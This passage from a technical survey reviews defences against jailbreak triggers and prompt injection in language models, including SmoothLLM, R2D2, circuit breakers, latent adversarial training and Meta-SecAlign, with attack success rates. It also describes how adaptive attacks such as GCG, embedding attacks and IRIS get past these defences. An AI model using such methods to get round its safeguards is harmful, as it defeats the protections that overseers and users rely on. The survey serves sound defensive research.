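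GCG triggers meet this condition. Without a defence, they succeeded on 98% of requests on Vicuna and 51% on Llama 2. When SmoothLLM used more than six copies of the prompt and replaced individual characters in them, both rates fell below 1%. Even two copies, which required one extra query, reduced the rate to 13.9% on Vicuna and 3.1% on Llama 2. SmoothLLM was less effective against PAIR's readable prompts, only halving their success rate on Vicuna and GPT-4.

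The method multiplies the computation needed for every answer by $N$, and it makes ordinary answers worse because it alters harmless prompts too. With 20 copies and 5% of characters changed, accuracy on PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning, fell from 76.7% to 70.3% for Llama 2 and from 77.4% to 71.9% for Vicuna. *Defending Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing* (2024) calls this trade-off unfavourable and proposes alterations that preserve the prompt's meaning.

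Robey and colleagues also describe a variant that answers the unaltered prompt if the vote finds no jailbreak. They report that this variant gives similar protection, with no loss on a test of instruction following. The protection is hard to explain, because if a trigger failed on the altered copies, the vote would find no jailbreak and the model would then answer the prompt with the trigger intact.

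The SmoothLLM paper tests an attacker who knows about the defence. The random character changes have no useful gradient, so the attacker optimized triggers against a differentiable imitation of the defence and then tried them on the real one. These triggers worked no better than ordinary ones. This is limited evidence of robustness, since the triggers had to transfer from the imitation.

### Training on GCG attacks

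Adversarial training had made classifiers harder to fool with HotFlip, but a faster version of it did not stop GCG. Finding GCG triggers took too long for Jain and colleagues to train on them, so they fine-tuned models on harmful prompts that people had written, paired with refusals. GCG's success rate stayed at 95% to 96%.

R2D2, the method that Mazeika and colleagues published with HarmBench, reduces this cost by reusing triggers. It keeps a pool of 180 attack prompts. At each training step, GCG improves eight of them for five steps against the current model, and the program then adjusts the model's weights to resist them. The pool gets harder as the model does, and the program periodically restarts a fifth of it for variety. For a target reply $t$, a refusal $r$ and an attack prompt $x$, the loss includes

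$$-\log\big(1 - p(t \mid x)\big) - \log p(r \mid x)$$

The first term penalizes the model for making the target reply likely. It is 2.30 when that reply's probability is 0.9, and 0.11 when it is 0.1. The second term rewards the refusal. A third term, for ordinary conversations, helps keep the model useful.

Training a 7B Mistral model took 16 hours on eight A100 GPUs. GCG then succeeded on 5.9% of requests to the trained model, compared with 31.8% for Llama 2 7B. The improvement was smaller for attacks that don't resemble GCG, including PAIR and TAP, so the model had partly learned to resist one kind of attack rather than to refuse harmful requests in general.

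### Training on internal representations

Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, avoided training on attacks. They reasoned that whatever prompt an attacker uses, the model must represent harmful content internally in order to write it. They ran harmful replies through both the original model and the one in training, and compared the activations $h_{\text{old}}$ and $h_{\text{new}}$ using the loss

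$$\max\big(0, \cos(h_{\text{old}}, h_{\text{new}})\big)$$

This loss reaches zero when the new activation $h_{\text{new}}$ is at right angles to the old one, $h_{\text{old}}$. For example, if $h_{\text{old}}$ is (3, 4), an $h_{\text{new}}$ of (4, −3) gives a loss of zero. The rest of the network can no longer use the activation as before, so the model tends to break off or produce nonsense. A second loss keeps activations for harmless conversations close to their old values.

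The table compares attack success rates with and without circuit breakers, and includes the R2D2 model. MT-Bench scores the quality of ordinary answers from 1 to 10. The embedding attack optimizes embeddings that don't have to match any token.

| Test | Mistral | R2D2 | Mistral with circuit breakers | Llama 3 8B | Llama 3 8B with circuit breakers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 57.8% | 16.5% | 4.9% | 12.4% | 1.2% |
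| GCG | 88.7% | 7.8% | 11.2% | 44.5% | 2.5% |
| PAIR | 69.5% | 59.9% | 23.3% | 18.7% | 7.5% |
| Compliant opening supplied | 95.0% | 46.9% | 4.9% | 84.9% | 3.3% |
| Embedding attack | 92.1% | 46.3% | 15.7% | 80.4% | 9.6% |
| MT-Bench score | 7.60 | 6.00 | 7.53 | 8.05 | 8.00 |

R2D2 did better against GCG, the attack it was trained on, but circuit breakers did much better against the others. The evaluation also included handwritten jailbreaks, AutoDAN, a version of TAP, requests in other languages and direct manipulation of activations.

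The size of R2D2's loss of usefulness is uncertain. This comparison puts it 1.6 points below Mistral's chat model on MT-Bench, but Mazeika and colleagues gave that chat model a lower score, 6.5, which reduces the gap to 0.5. Circuit breakers hardly changed MT-Bench scores, but they increased refusals of ordinary requests from 2.2% to 6.2% on Llama 3 and from 2.0% to 3.4% on Mistral.

Later attacks did better. In *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*, Schwinn (2024) made a few simple changes to the embedding attack, which then succeeded every time. Users cannot type such embeddings, so this does not show that a text trigger would work as well. But text triggers also improved. Huang and colleagues report that IRIS triggers learned on the undefended Llama 3 succeeded on 25% of HarmBench requests. GCG's success rate of 2.5% was low mostly because its usual loss is weak.

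Latent adversarial training combines an attack with changes to activations. Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, searched for a small change $\delta$ to the prompt's activations $h$ that makes a harmful reply $\tilde{y}$ likely, and then trained the model to give a refusal $y$ despite that change. In outline:

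$$\delta^\star = \arg\min_{\lVert \delta \rVert \le \epsilon} \; -\log p_\theta(\tilde{y} \mid h + \delta), \qquad \min_\theta \; -\log p_\theta(y \mid h + \delta^\star)$$

Activations are continuous, so gradient descent finds $\delta$ quickly without converting it to tokens. The method used about 36 times fewer GPU hours than R2D2.

On Llama 3 8B, GCG's success rate fell from 19.7% to 0.9%, and PAIR's from 8.9% to 3.3%. Accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell from 63.8% to 61.3%, and the model still answered 99.8% of harmless requests. Ordinary refusal training accounted for much of the gain against GCG. Alone, it reduced GCG's success rate to 3.9%, but it made PAIR more successful. The full method also attacked the input embeddings during training, and the Llama 3 experiment didn't test the two additions separately. Sheshadri and colleagues could still jailbreak the finished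 model by hand.

### Training against injected instructions

Triggers can also strengthen prompt injections, instructions that a third party hides in text an assistant will process. Refusal training does not cover this case, because the hidden instruction may be harmless in itself.

Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-SecAlign*, used DPO to train models to ignore instructions inserted in untrusted data. Each training prompt marks the user's instruction as trusted and the accompanying data, which contains a second instruction, as untrusted. In one example, the user asks for a recipe, and the data contains the word "Omelette" followed by a question about the history of yoga. The preferred answer is a recipe and the rejected one is about yoga. The model generates both answers itself before training, so training changes its style as little as possible.

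An earlier version of the defence always put the inserted instruction at the end of the data. Models learned to ignore whatever came last, including real requests, and a 70B Llama model's score on AgentDojo, a test of tool use, fell from 59.8% to 6.2%. Chen and colleagues therefore put about half of the inserted instructions at the beginning. The new model scored 84.5% on AgentDojo and lost at most 2.7 percentage points on any of eight tests of usefulness.

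On AlpacaFarm, a benchmark of ordinary instructions with injections added, ready-made attacks succeeded in 95.7% of cases before training and 0.5% after. The success rate of GCG, which optimized a trigger against each model, fell only from 98.1% to 47.1%. On an 8B model, GCG's rate fell from 87.0% to 20.7%. Chen and colleagues say that the model remains vulnerable to strong adaptive attacks, and the best optimizer in *Claudini* later succeeded every time. The training also doesn't protect against attacks by the user.

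### Testing against an informed attacker

The gap between 0.5% and 47.1% illustrates the main objection to most reported defence results, which is that blocking old triggers does not show that a defence can withstand an attacker who knows about it and searches for new ones. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) adapted attacks to 12 recent defences, including circuit breakers and Meta-SecAlign, and bypassed them, with success rates above 90% for most.

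Security researchers normally assume that an attacker knows a system's design and has ample computing power. Nasr and colleagues adopt this standard because they want to know whether a defence works, not how much computation it takes to break. They distinguish a defence that would take an infeasible amount of computation to break from one that a cluster of GPUs could break in a few days. Their result covers several kinds of attack, and they call current gradient-based attacks unreliable, so a defence they broke may still stop many learned triggers. The *Claudini* team argues that automated attacks tailored to the defence should now be the minimum test.

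Many evaluations still rely on older attacks. In *Dynamic Deep Prompt Optimization for Defending Against Jailbreak Attacks on LLMs*, Obidov, Yu and colleagues (2026) propose a small network that reads the model's activations and inserts a protective embedding suited to each prompt. Their tests use nine kinds of input, six of them from trigger searches published between 2019 and 2023. Success against these would show that the defence handles familiar triggers, but not how it performs against triggers optimized with the small network taken into account.

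Some laboratories publish results for optimized triggers. Google DeepMind's 2025 paper gives detection rates for its perplexity filter on Gemini 1.5 Flash and Pro, and researchers at Meta and the University of California, Berkeley, report GCG results for Meta-SecAlign. Neither set of results covers a leading model from 2026. Chen and colleagues also tested GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, but with ready-made injections. On SEP, one of their benchmarks, these succeeded in 52.6% of cases against GPT-5 and 74.6% against Gemini 3 Pro. An optimized trigger might succeed more often, but GCG can't run directly on closed models.

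Jain and colleagues argue that imperfect defences can still be useful in practice. Finding a trigger with GCG took 100,000 to a million times as much computation as a typical attack on an image classifier, so a defence that multiplies the computation again may deter a real attacker. They regard robustness to an attacker with full access as an aspiration, since companies can keep their filters and paraphrasers secret. Perplexity filters also block published GCG triggers, which anyone can paste in without skill or computing power.

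Jain and colleagues suggest sending the prompts a filter flags to a second defence, such as paraphrasing, instead of rejecting them. If the filter flags 6% of ordinary prompts and paraphrasing makes the answers to those prompts 10% worse, answers to ordinary prompts get only 0.6% worse on average.

The compute needed to find a trigger is a weaker deterrent for universal triggers, since they need only one search. The amount needed also depends on how good optimizers are. Jain and colleagues warned in 2023 that text optimizers might improve, and AI-designed search algorithms and better loss functions have since made the attacks stronger.
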